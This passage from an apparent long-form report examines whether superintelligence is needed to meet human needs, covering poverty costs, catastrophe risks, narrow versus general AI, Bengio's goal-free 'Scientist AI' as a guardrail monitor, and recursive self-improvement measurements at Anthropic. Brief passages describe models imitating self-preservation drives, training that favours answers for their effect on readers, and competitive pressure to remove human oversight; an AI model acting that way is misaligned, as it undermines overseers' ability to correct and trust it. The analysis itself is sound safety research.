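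The poor might even be worse off at first. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise in the early years, because investors would outbid other buyers, such as a government trying to build a rural clinic, for machinery and construction workers.

### What it would cost to end extreme poverty now

The share of people in extreme poverty, on the older definition of less than $2.15 a day in 2017 prices, fell from 41 per cent in 1981 to 8 per cent in 2024. In *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of nearly ending extreme poverty with cash payments, using household surveys from 23 countries that contain half of the world's extremely poor people. Because officials cannot observe what every family consumes, the programme they modelled bases each payment on things officials can check, such as what a house is made of.

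Cutting the global poverty rate to 1 per cent would cost about $318 billion a year. That is 0.3 per cent of world GDP and a seventh of what people spend on alcoholic drinks. If the world economy grows by 3 per cent a year, it adds that amount in about five weeks.

The figure is for a payment made every year, and half of it rests on extrapolation to countries outside the sample. The World Bank has since raised its poverty line to $3 a day in 2021 prices, which makes the cost 1.6 times as high in the 23 countries. If the same ratio held elsewhere, the global cost would be about 0.5 per cent of GDP. The payments could also push up recipient countries' exchange rates. And $3 a day is far too little for health and autonomy as Doyal and Gough define them, and cash cannot buy treatment where there is no clinic. Even so, the true cost would have to be many times the estimate before the world could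 not afford it.

Most poor countries would need help from abroad to pay for it, because the average country in the sample would have to spend 11 per cent of its own GDP. In 2023, foreign aid for all purposes from the rich countries of the OECD came to 0.21 per cent of world GDP, and Sahoo and colleagues note that it has fallen sharply since.

### What more intelligence would add

One obstacle today is a lack of information about who is poor. If officials knew exactly how far each household fell below the line, they could close every gap for 0.08 per cent of world GDP, so most of the $318 billion cost comes from not knowing. AI can already help identify poor households. Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues tested machine learning on mobile phone data from Bangladesh and Togo in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*. The usual method, which predicts a household's poverty from a survey of its visible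 characteristics, was more accurate. Phone data gave better value when a programme had a small budget and many households to screen, and could be the best choice for up to 30 per cent of countries' programmes.

A superintelligence would presumably estimate a family's income more accurately, but it would need detailed data about how the family lives. A government that held such data on every poor household could use it for other purposes. A superintelligence would also save little on administration, because registering a household costs about $1 to $3 and delivering the money typically costs up to 3 per cent of the amount.

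Growth might help more than information. If world income rose tenfold while the poverty line stayed where it is, the cost of ending extreme poverty would fall from 0.3 to 0.03 per cent of income, which might be too little for even reluctant voters to notice. If machines also made food and housing cheaper, each payment would go further. An advocate of superintelligence can therefore accept that the obstacle is political and still argue that abundance would reduce it.

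It is hard to know how much weight to give the hope that superintelligence could end poverty. Ending poverty would already cost only 0.3 per cent of world GDP, and governments have not paid for it, which suggests that cost is not the main obstacle. Economic growth has a better record than aid of reducing poverty. Sahoo and colleagues point out that the large fall in poverty since 1981 came alongside growth, and that on current trends it may stall. A boom that reached poor countries could lift people out of poverty even if no government voted for aid. But people who escaped poverty in the past did so largely by earning more, and whether poor people could still do that in an automated economy depends on wages and ownership.

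Technology can also reach people where money does not. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that it often has advantages over aid, which comes with conditions, and over institutional reform, which can take decades. Their example is the telephone, which helped people in low-income countries earn a living, learn and get help in emergencies. Phones suit this argument unusually well because a trader can carry one to a village and sell it, whereas a water system needs pipes that someone has to maintain for decades.

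### Pandemics, war and climate change

Bostrom hoped in 2003 that a superintelligence would protect people from other dangerous technologies if it was developed before them. MacAskill and Moorhouse, however, think a burst of invention would significantly raise the yearly risk of a global catastrophe for many years, because new weapons would arrive in the same short period as the defences against them.

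Pandemics show why the order in which technologies arrive matters. AI could develop vaccines and help people track new pathogens and design better protective equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air. But the same progress would make it cheaper and easier to engineer a pathogen, and they warn that without substantial defences a single release could kill most people on Earth. An attacker would need to succeed only once, while defenders would have to fit lamps in millions of buildings and fill warehouses with masks, only as fast as factories and public budgets allowed. Governments could begin stockpiling now, without superintelligence, if they agreed to pay for it.

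The most interesting way AI could reduce the danger of war is through diplomacy. Nearly every major country would probably prefer that nobody developed biological weapons, but none can be sure that the others aren't developing them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could inspect sites without revealing unrelated secrets. AI delegates could also negotiate using confidential information, report only the agreed deal and delete the rest. These tools would remove a real obstacle to treaties, but each government would first have to trust the inspecting system, which its rival might have built or tampered with. Some governments also stay out of treaties because they want the weapons.

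Meanwhile, weapons would improve. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that one insect-sized armed drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. A much larger industrial base could also produce much larger nuclear arsenals. Even a defensive invention could be dangerous, because a country with a reliable missile shield could launch a nuclear attack without fearing retaliation, and a rival that saw the shield coming might strike before it was finished. The growth that could end poverty adds to this pressure because, as Binder notes, a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production.

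Leaders would have less time to handle all this. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century running ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a different and much riskier course. AI advisers could speed up the analysis, but the people making the decision would still need time to change their minds.

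Climate change is the shared danger that engineering could do most to reduce. The price of solar panels has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, and AI might cut it further or find cheap ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air. But fast growth would create new reasons to burn fossil fuels. Binder finds that at today's costs, an automated economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double in size. Suppose one country burns coal and gas and doubles its economy every year, while its neighbour does not burn them and doubles its economy every two years. After four years, the first economy has grown sixteenfold and the second fourfold. Unless clean energy became the cheaper way to grow quickly, the neighbour would have to accept falling behind, or the two countries would have to make an agreement and keep it.

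### Output and needs

An economy could grow at Binder's maximum rate without feeding anyone. He describes its output as mostly machinery, materials, energy and factories, and he expects the countries and companies that own the machines to reinvest most of what they make to keep up with one another. In Forethought's interview *How fast is post AGI growth*, he also discusses why cheap, disposable infrastructure would make sense in such an economy. Such infrastructure might suit a robot factory but not a town, which needs water mains that last.

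*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) makes a general case against judging AI by economic output. The paper comes from the post-growth school of economics, which rejects GDP growth as a goal for rich countries. It argues that extra income does little for wellbeing once people's needs are met, and that production is closely tied to the use of energy and materials. Efficiency saves fewer resources than engineers hope, because when a factory learns to make more from less, its owners tend to expand production. This is called the rebound effect. The paper proposes that societies aim for enough instead of as much as possible, and cap their total use of resources.

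Developers train models to complete tasks and follow instructions, and a model does not acquire a goal merely because its maker wants higher sales. This weakens the school's claim that developing AGI in a growth-oriented economy would mean training it to pursue exponential growth. It is more plausible that companies will use AI for whatever is profitable, which often isn't what poor people need. Also, the school's objection to growth is aimed at rich countries, whereas in Malawi, where most households are below the poverty line, people need much more output.

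Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's standard is that everyone should benefit materially, however large the output is. They hold that an opportunity to benefit is not enough, and that even people who contributed nothing to the technology's development have a claim. One reason they give is that every invention draws on knowledge that people all over the world have built up together. They suggest means such as openly released models, free services, and provision by the state.

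A boom that didn't benefit the poorest would fail this standard, but the standard doesn't specify how much each person should gain. A family that got a cheaper phone because of the boom but still drank dirty water would have benefited materially, though it would need clean water as urgently as before.

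## Could narrower AI systems meet the same needs?

Someone could accept that AI might cure diseases and make goods cheap, and still see no reason to build a superintelligence. The alternative is to develop systems that are superhuman in medicine, energy or materials but are not general, or have no aims of their own. If such systems brought most of the benefit at less risk, fewer needs would go unmet without superintelligence, and the case for a rapid transition would be much weaker. People would also lose less from a delay if death rates were already falling.

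### What the proposals leave out

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, is the usual example of a successful narrow system. Proteins are chains of small molecules that fold into complicated shapes, and working out one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. In 2020, AlphaFold predicted many shapes about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them, and DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. It can't do unrelated tasks such as sending an email, and people generally don't worry that it will resist being switched off.

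K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, extended this idea to the whole economy in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposed that people could get the abilities of a superintelligence from many separate services, such as one that designs circuits and another that tests software. Some services would develop new ones, so AI could speed up AI research without any single system that had broad goals. Drexler wrote this before language models became good at many tasks. Companies have since found it convenient to train one general model and give it different instructions for each job, so many of his separate services would now run on the same model.

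The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, would instead regulate a combination of properties. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would allow powerful systems that lack at least one of the three, which gives regulators something to check. AlphaFold, for example, is highly intelligent in its field but neither general nor autonomous, and a self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. All three properties come in degrees, though, and the leading systems of 2026 already have a good deal of each.

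Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, wants superhuman systems for particular domains, with limits on their autonomy. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) expects this approach to deliver almost all the benefits of AI while avoiding the most extreme risks. Two of his examples, medical diagnosis and clean energy, are particular domains. The third is a cheap AI companion for everyone who wants one, which would help its owner learn, get things done and feel supported. Such a companion seems hard to confine to a domain, because there may be no subject it could safely know nothing about.

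### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would have general knowledge but no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent by three properties that come in degrees: intelligence, goals, and "affordances", meaning ways to act on the world. The Scientist AI would have intelligence, but its only action would be to state how probable something is.

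Today's language models learn first by predicting text that people wrote and then from rewards for answers that people like. Bengio fears that the first stage teaches a model to imitate human drives such as self-preservation, and that the second favours answers for their effect on the reader. If a journal article contains the sentence "this compound kills the tuberculosis bacterium", an ordinary model learns that people write such sentences. A Scientist AI's training data would instead record that its authors made this claim, and the system would separately estimate how likely the claim is to be true, given the rest of the data.

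Such a system could still help run a laboratory. If two theories of a disease both fit the evidence, a system that only predicts results can find a good experiment to test them, one for which they predict different results. It could also act as a guardrail, estimating the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the estimate was too high. To do this, it would have to be at least as capable as the AI it was checking.

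Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to show mathematically that training would rarely produce a dangerous predictor. Their main result has a simple form:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Setting a network's initial values at random many times would produce many predictors, which could be grouped by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

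Those numbers are only an illustration. The argument for a tiny R is that a serious catastrophe would require the predictor to underestimate harm on many separate questions in a coordinated way, which a random network would almost never do. The argument for a modest C is that training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its answers, so only accidental correlation could steer it towards the dangerous cases. Both arguments are plausible, but neither measures R or C. The design also needs a method for sorting the world's text into claims and facts, and the paper sets requirements for that method but doesn't supply one.

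Even a perfect proof would cover only the predictor. Bengio and colleagues leave out harm caused by honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or any agent that someone builds around the predictor. Such an agent would not be difficult to build. In the 2025 paper, they explain that a user could ask the predictor what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, feed in the result and ask again. They propose guardrails, tight security and laws as remedies.

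Scientist AI is also an odd member of this group because it could itself become superintelligent. Bengio and colleagues propose using it, among other things, to help people build superintelligence more safely. Their argument is therefore mainly against superhuman agents, and someone who wants cures as soon as possible could accept it without giving up on superhuman intelligence.

### Is there one thing called intelligence?

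The philosopher Tanya de Villiers-Botha argues for limited AI systems in *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a chapter in the 2026 collection *Computers with Salaries and Cemeteries*. She denies that intelligence is a single scale on which superintelligence sits above people. Caterpillars, bats and chimpanzees have different abilities that suit their different lives. An extra ability isn't always an advantage, since it may use more energy or bring in more information than the animal can process in time.

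Calling a system "more intelligent" means little without specifying in what respect and for what purpose. De Villiers-Botha imagines a system with every possible cognitive ability at its maximum. Nobody knows how to build it, and it might need so much computing power and time that its answer to climate change would come too late. A useful system would have to work on human problems and finish in time to help, so it would have to ignore most of what it could consider.

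This argument works well against treating superintelligence as magic, but it is weaker support for the claim that narrow systems are enough. Few advocates need a system with every possible ability. They need one that beats people at the abilities that matter for medicine or engineering, and those may well improve together. The same training methods and money can improve many abilities at once, and a developer whose system is held back by one weak skill has good reason to work on that skill next.

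De Villiers-Botha also points out two difficulties for limited systems. First, designers who restrict a system might unknowingly remove the ability that the solution required. Second, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, she argues that greater intelligence requires greater autonomy, because a system must be free to set its own goals if it is to find what people have missed. AlphaFold is a counterexample for well-defined problems, since people chose the goal and it still did what they could not. Her argument is stronger for problems that nobody has yet managed to define. She concludes that the hoped-for benefits are too uncertain to justify large risks now, but she does not conclude that narrower systems would supply those benefits.

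Some AI researchers also favour specialisation. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) question whether even humans are truly general and argue that developers should aim for superhuman performance in specialised tasks. But they define their goal as intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do. Such a system might be very efficient, but it would lack the limited reach that makes AlphaFold reassuring.

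### A new antibiotic

Antibiotics are a fair test because people clearly need them and narrow AI has already done well in this area. In 2020, Jonathan Stokes, James Collins and colleagues at MIT trained a neural network on about 2,300 molecules, each labelled by whether it stopped *E. coli* from growing. They then used the network to screen about 6,000 compounds already investigated for other purposes, and found one previously studied as a diabetes treatment. The team named it halicin and showed that it killed several drug-resistant bacteria and worked in infected mice. In 2025, Collins's laboratory used AI to design new molecules from scratch, and two of them worked in mice against drug-resistant gonorrhoea and the hospital infection MRSA.

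None of this required a system that could hold a conversation. But finding the molecule is only part of the work:

| Step | What a specialised system can do | What else the step needs |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the infection | Forecast where resistance will spread | Judgement about which patients most need a drug |
| Find a molecule | Search or design millions of candidates | Laboratory tests to train the system and check its choices |
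| Rule out poisons | Predict some kinds of toxicity | Animal tests, because data on harm to people is scarce |
| Make the molecule | Suggest a series of chemical reactions | Someone to work out why a reaction failed |
| Learn how it works | Predict which bacterial protein it attaches to | Experiments that could prove the prediction wrong |
| Test it in patients | Help to select patients and read scans | Years of trials, and people who can interpret a surprise |
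| Get it to patients | Forecast demand | Money, a working health service and rules against overuse |

The tasks in the right-hand column that require thought call for general ability, but not for superintelligence. Human scientists have that ability, and today's general models can assist them. Human scientists are scarce, and a superintelligence that did the work of a million tireless ones could speed up some steps, though not the trials. That would make the work faster, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is necessary. Ordinary experts with specialised tools seem able to develop the antibiotic.

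The problem in the last row may be the hardest to fix. Doctors try to keep a new antibiotic in reserve to prevent bacteria from becoming resistant to it, so it sells badly. The American company Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in 2018 and filed for bankruptcy less than a year later. Any kind of AI could make the next antibiotic cheaper to discover, but someone would still have to pay to keep it available.

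*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) proposes a rule for police forces that also suits this question. People should prefer a narrow tool to a general system when the narrow tool could solve the problem and they have the data, methods and expertise to build it. A narrow tool has a fixed task and measurable outputs, so people can test it properly. In many cases, according to the paper, no narrow tool will be possible because the data doesn't exist, the task is too new or the cost is too high. The search for antibacterial molecules meets the rule's conditions. Researchers still disagree about the cause of Alzheimer's, so it is much less clear what anyone would train a narrow tool to predict for that disease.

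### Specialised and general systems in 2025 and 2026

General systems have overtaken specialised ones fastest in mathematics. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard with systems it had built for mathematics. People first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on a single problem. A year later, a version of DeepMind's general Gemini model reached gold-medal standard working in ordinary language, within the contest's limit of four and a half hours a session.

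Biology is different because much of the relevant information is in measurements rather than text. When a task requires a protein's structure, it makes sense for a general model to run AlphaFold or one of its successors. Claude's protein designs show that a general model can now do work that used to require a specialist, but they don't show whether it does that work better than a specialised system would.

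General models can help choose what to investigate, which AlphaFold can't do. In 2025, José Penadés of Imperial College London asked Google's AI co-scientist, which runs on Gemini, how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Within about two days it proposed the explanation that his group had reached after years of work and had not yet published. But the group had published part of the answer in 2023, so the system had less to work out than early reports suggested. As with the enzymes that Claude's agents found, it is hard to say how much of the discovery was already in the published literature.

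Suleyman's main evidence for a domain-specific superintelligence also supports general models. He reports that MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic system, solved 85 per cent of a set of very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors solved at most about 20 per cent. The doctors in Microsoft's comparison worked without the colleagues, reference books and internet searches they could normally turn to for a puzzling patient. MAI-DxO is a set of procedures for directing general language models, and Microsoft got its best result with o3, which OpenAI had trained for many kinds of reasoning. Microsoft gave the model a narrow job, but another user could give the same model a different one.

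These results favour general models working with specialised tools, at least for projects with many different steps. They don't show that the general model must be superhuman or choose its own aims. No one has yet fairly compared a well-funded team of scientists using narrow tools with a general AI system on the same medical problem, from the first idea to a treatment.

### The pull towards agents

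Even if narrow systems could meet most needs, companies might still build more general ones. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contrasts a tool that carries out an instruction such as "send this email" with an agent that pursues an outcome such as "increase customer satisfaction". Most customers want the outcome. With a tool, they still have to decide on each step, and paying people to make those decisions may cost more than the software.

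Bengio and colleagues add that competition between companies and between armies favors more autonomous systems, because waiting for human approval delays action. They cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion, far more than anyone has invested in it so far. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts that superhuman ability may not require agency, but expects the systems with the greatest impact to be fully autonomous agents because of pressure to reduce human oversight.

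Businesses can have a financial reason to choose narrower models. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) argues that an agent typically uses only a small part of what a large model can do, so a small model trained for the particular task would often suffice and run more efficiently. Defenders of large models reply that even a narrow task can benefit from a broad understanding of language and the world. If the paper is right, businesses will buy many small models. But a company could connect fifty of them into an agent that runs its whole sales operation, and what that agent could do would depend more on how the models were connected than on the size of any one of them.

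Bengio answers the commercial objection by putting the agency where people can see it. In the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, ordinary program code or human staff would search databases and run experiments, while the predictor would only estimate probabilities. The goals would be written down for auditors to read. This might satisfy a drug company, which has to explain its decisions to regulators anyway. It would appeal less to a hedge fund or an army, because every check takes time. The paper leaves the design of a full agent of this kind to later work.

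Suleyman, who works in the industry, acknowledges the same problem. He writes that less safe versions of superintelligence may be able to develop faster and operate more freely, so a company that accepts limits could fall behind one that doesn't. He thinks companies and governments will have to coordinate to overcome this.

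## How fast could AI go from today's systems to superintelligence?

If companies keep building more general AI systems, as customers and competitors push them to, those systems will do a growing share of the work of developing their successors. How soon superintelligence arrives depends largely on how much this speeds up their development.

Debates about the pace of AI often mix up how fast systems improve, how fast organizations adopt them, and how soon people benefit. AI systems can improve quickly while hospitals adopt them slowly, and a hospital can adopt a system years before its patients live any longer. The blogger technologik, in *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, accepts that AI already helps improve AI models, but suspects that better models will do less than people assume to remove the barriers to wider economic change. The two-year definition of a rapid transition covers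 only growth in capability, so a transition could be rapid and still leave most people living much as before.

### A small model of recursive self-improvement

Suppose AI systems do all the research at an AI company, and the company buys no more chips. It can then get more research done only by making its software more efficient, so that the same chips do more work. Doubling software efficiency is like doubling the number of researchers, who then look for the next improvement.

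Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly the good ideas run out. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever the total amount of research done so far doubles. At r = 1.5, total research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.5), or about 1.59, to double efficiency once. Each doubling therefore needs 1.59 times as much new research as the one before. But the research force has doubled in the meantime, so the work takes 1.59 ÷ 2, or 0.79 times as long. In general:

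time for a doubling = time for the previous doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much research as the last. Twice as many researchers can't keep up with that, so it takes 1.35 times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the model gives these times:

| r | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.4 months | 3 weeks | 26 months |
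| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 20 months | 7 years | 27 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. At r = 1.5, the formula implies infinitely many more doublings in the three months after the tenth. Software efficiency can't grow without limit, so some factor missing from the formula would have to slow the process down.

Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. In this model, one follows only if r is above 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to Good's argument. Sceptics, for their part, need to show more than that ideas get harder to find, since that happens even at r = 1.5. They need to show that ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

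The total time also depends on how long the first doubling takes. If it took one month, ten doublings at r = 0.7 would take about four and a half years. A company that suddenly replaced a few thousand human researchers with millions of AI ones might well get a first doubling that fast. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a calculation in which full automation brings 3.5 years of progress in its first year, with r at 0.7 and no extra chips.

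Nobody knows how many doublings separate AI that can automate AI research from superintelligence. If three were enough and the first took six months, the transition would take about 15 months at r = 1.5 and 25 months at r = 0.7, which is a small difference. The difference would be much larger if ten were needed.

### What the model leaves out

The formula includes researchers as the only input to research, but researchers also need chips to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research computing power for final training runs, and the rest for experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of those colleagues, had earlier tried to estimate how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, but their findings were inconclusive.

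A lack of good data could also hold models back, though much past progress in software seems to have come from using the same data more efficiently.

AI will probably be better at improving some parts of training than others. Suppose a training run has two necessary steps that each use half of the computing power. If AI reduced one step's computing needs to almost nothing, the run would still need half as much computing power as before, so efficiency would at most double. Progress would then stall until AI could improve the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind. They think AI will help most where results are easy to check, such as in making a model run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model.

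The assumption of fixed hardware makes the model too pessimistic in another way. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and better AI brings in money that pays for more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this economic feedback. In one simple simulation that assumes full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years. Superintelligence would presumably come well before that point, but the simulation doesn't give a date for it.

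### How large is r?

Researchers can estimate r by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both grow about threefold a year. This makes r about 1, the threshold between progress speeding up and slowing down.

Small changes in the data change the answer a lot. In one estimate they list, efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would make r about 2.1. But effort may have grown faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort grew tenfold a year and efficiency only threefold, r would be about 0.5. If the first doubling took six months, ten doublings would take about 19 months at r = 2.1 and about five centuries at r = 0.5.

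People still direct AI research, so today's situation needs a different test. Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each gain in capability speeds up research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the research institute Epoch AI's composite of many benchmark scores. On their figures, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. When r is 1, progress can sustain its own acceleration only if those 4.5 points also roughly double research productivity, a gain of about 15 per cent per point.

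In a 2026 note for METR, the AI evaluation organisation where they both work, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham estimate that each point of AI capability raises research productivity by about 9 per cent. They base this on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency would raise research productivity by only about half, which is substantial but too little to keep progress accelerating without more people and chips. They call the calculation rough and add that the gain per point has been rising, and they say they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

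Their note also explains why people who agree on the facts can disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. Some use the term whenever AI contributes to its own development, while others reserve it for AI that improves itself without human help. Amodei wrote in September that it was starting to happen across the industry, by which he meant AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He said this had made AI advance "drastically faster" since roughly the summer.

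### Measurements inside Anthropic

Outsiders had a chance to check that claim this autumn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of work inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

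METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration was as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which benchmarks measure best.

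The estimate depends on which models are included. Bot Mutiny reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One possible reason for the gap is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Mowshowitz notes that if unreleased models are left out, the data could support the view that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

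AI's contribution to the acceleration is even harder to estimate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. Epoch AI's earlier *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) gives some support to that caution. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new training method can speed up progress whether people or AI devised it.

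Reports from Anthropic's staff are much more favorable than the benchmark results. Those who used its most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic has also reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It warned that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines of code and not their quality.

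METR's own trials give a reason to distrust what people say about their productivity, and METR notes that programmers' estimates of their own speed-up can be quite unreliable. In early 2025, open-source programmers took 19 per cent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. In a later trial, METR (2026) estimated that programmers from the original group finished 18 per cent sooner with AI, and new recruits 4 per cent sooner, though neither result ruled out a slowdown. METR thought the true gain could be much higher, because the people and tasks with most to gain were dropping out of the experiment.

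A large gain in staff productivity need not speed up AI progress by the same amount. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated from the code figures that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming the code was as good as before. Some of his colleagues disagreed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a best guess that staff doing everything four times as fast would make AI progress only 1.75 times as fast. If that relationship held at higher speeds, staff would have to work between five and six times as fast to double the pace of progress. A 12-fold gain would then be too high to fit METR's central estimate but would fit within its range.

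The public cannot check most of this. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to verify. He also agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research by an amount that is hard to determine (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

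The uncertainty matters in practice because Anthropic has set itself a threshold of two years of progress in one. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says the company plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by then. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version called it plausible that the company had passed that factor, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish that figure from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

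### Will the acceleration continue?

A company could double its pace once and then stay at the new pace. An intelligence explosion would require each generation of AI to speed up the development of the next by enough to overcome the growing difficulty of the work. METR saw no clear evidence that computing power, experiments, data or a shortage of new ideas would block further progress over the next 12 months. But it was not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

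People also still direct the work. METR's staff heard that most of the speed-up came from AI assisting researchers, with some signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's caution that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

Sceptics give several reasons to expect a slowdown, which the economics writer Noah Smith summarises on his blog, Noahpinion. The technologist Ramez Naam argued there in September that AI could automate only short pieces of AI research, and that each further gain would need exponentially more chips and money. He also saw no sign that progress had accelerated. METR's later figures are evidence against that last claim, at least for Anthropic, but not against the others. The economists Luis Garicano and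 Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but note that each unit of progress has needed more research spending than the one before. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI improved very quickly because it could practise on thousands of problems with answers that a computer can check. He estimates that an automated researcher, working ten times as fast as a person and never stopping, would do about 50 times as much work in a week. The comparison with mathematics works well for tasks such as making code run faster, but less well for a new training method that, unlike a proof, can be evaluated only after weeks on a large cluster of chips.

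### Forecasts

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked how soon superintelligence would follow AI that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. The median answer was a 10 per cent chance within two years and a 75 per cent chance within 30. For the same periods, participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence gave 15 and 90 per cent, while the most-cited AI researchers gave 5 and 50 per cent.

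Only 170 of the 549 people Müller and Bostrom approached replied, including 29 of the 100 most-cited researchers, and response rates were highest among people who had attended conferences that one or the other had helped to organise. The survey also measures the time to superintelligence from the point when AI can do most jobs. AI might automate AI research before then, when it would have further to go to reach superintelligence. The results are best read as a record of what specialists thought before language models became useful.

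Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites more recent estimates from interviews with AI researchers, which suggest that automated research would speed up progress by a factor of between two and 20. If superintelligence lay ten years of ordinary progress beyond automated research, it would arrive after five years at twice the usual pace, or six months at 20 times. Tom Davidson, whose work on feedback loops appears above, has suggested that capabilities could grow a thousandfold in one year. If that meant software efficiency, it would be ten doublings, and at r = 1.5 the first would have to take less than three months.

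Some forecasters have recently been too cautious about the early stages. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and found that AI research there could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of 2027. Todd's date assumes the remaining tasks are about as easy to automate as those already automated, but companies tend to automate the easy tasks first. Even if he is right, the two-year period would start only then, and his extrapolation doesn't predict how long the rest would take.

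### Fast progress without an explosion

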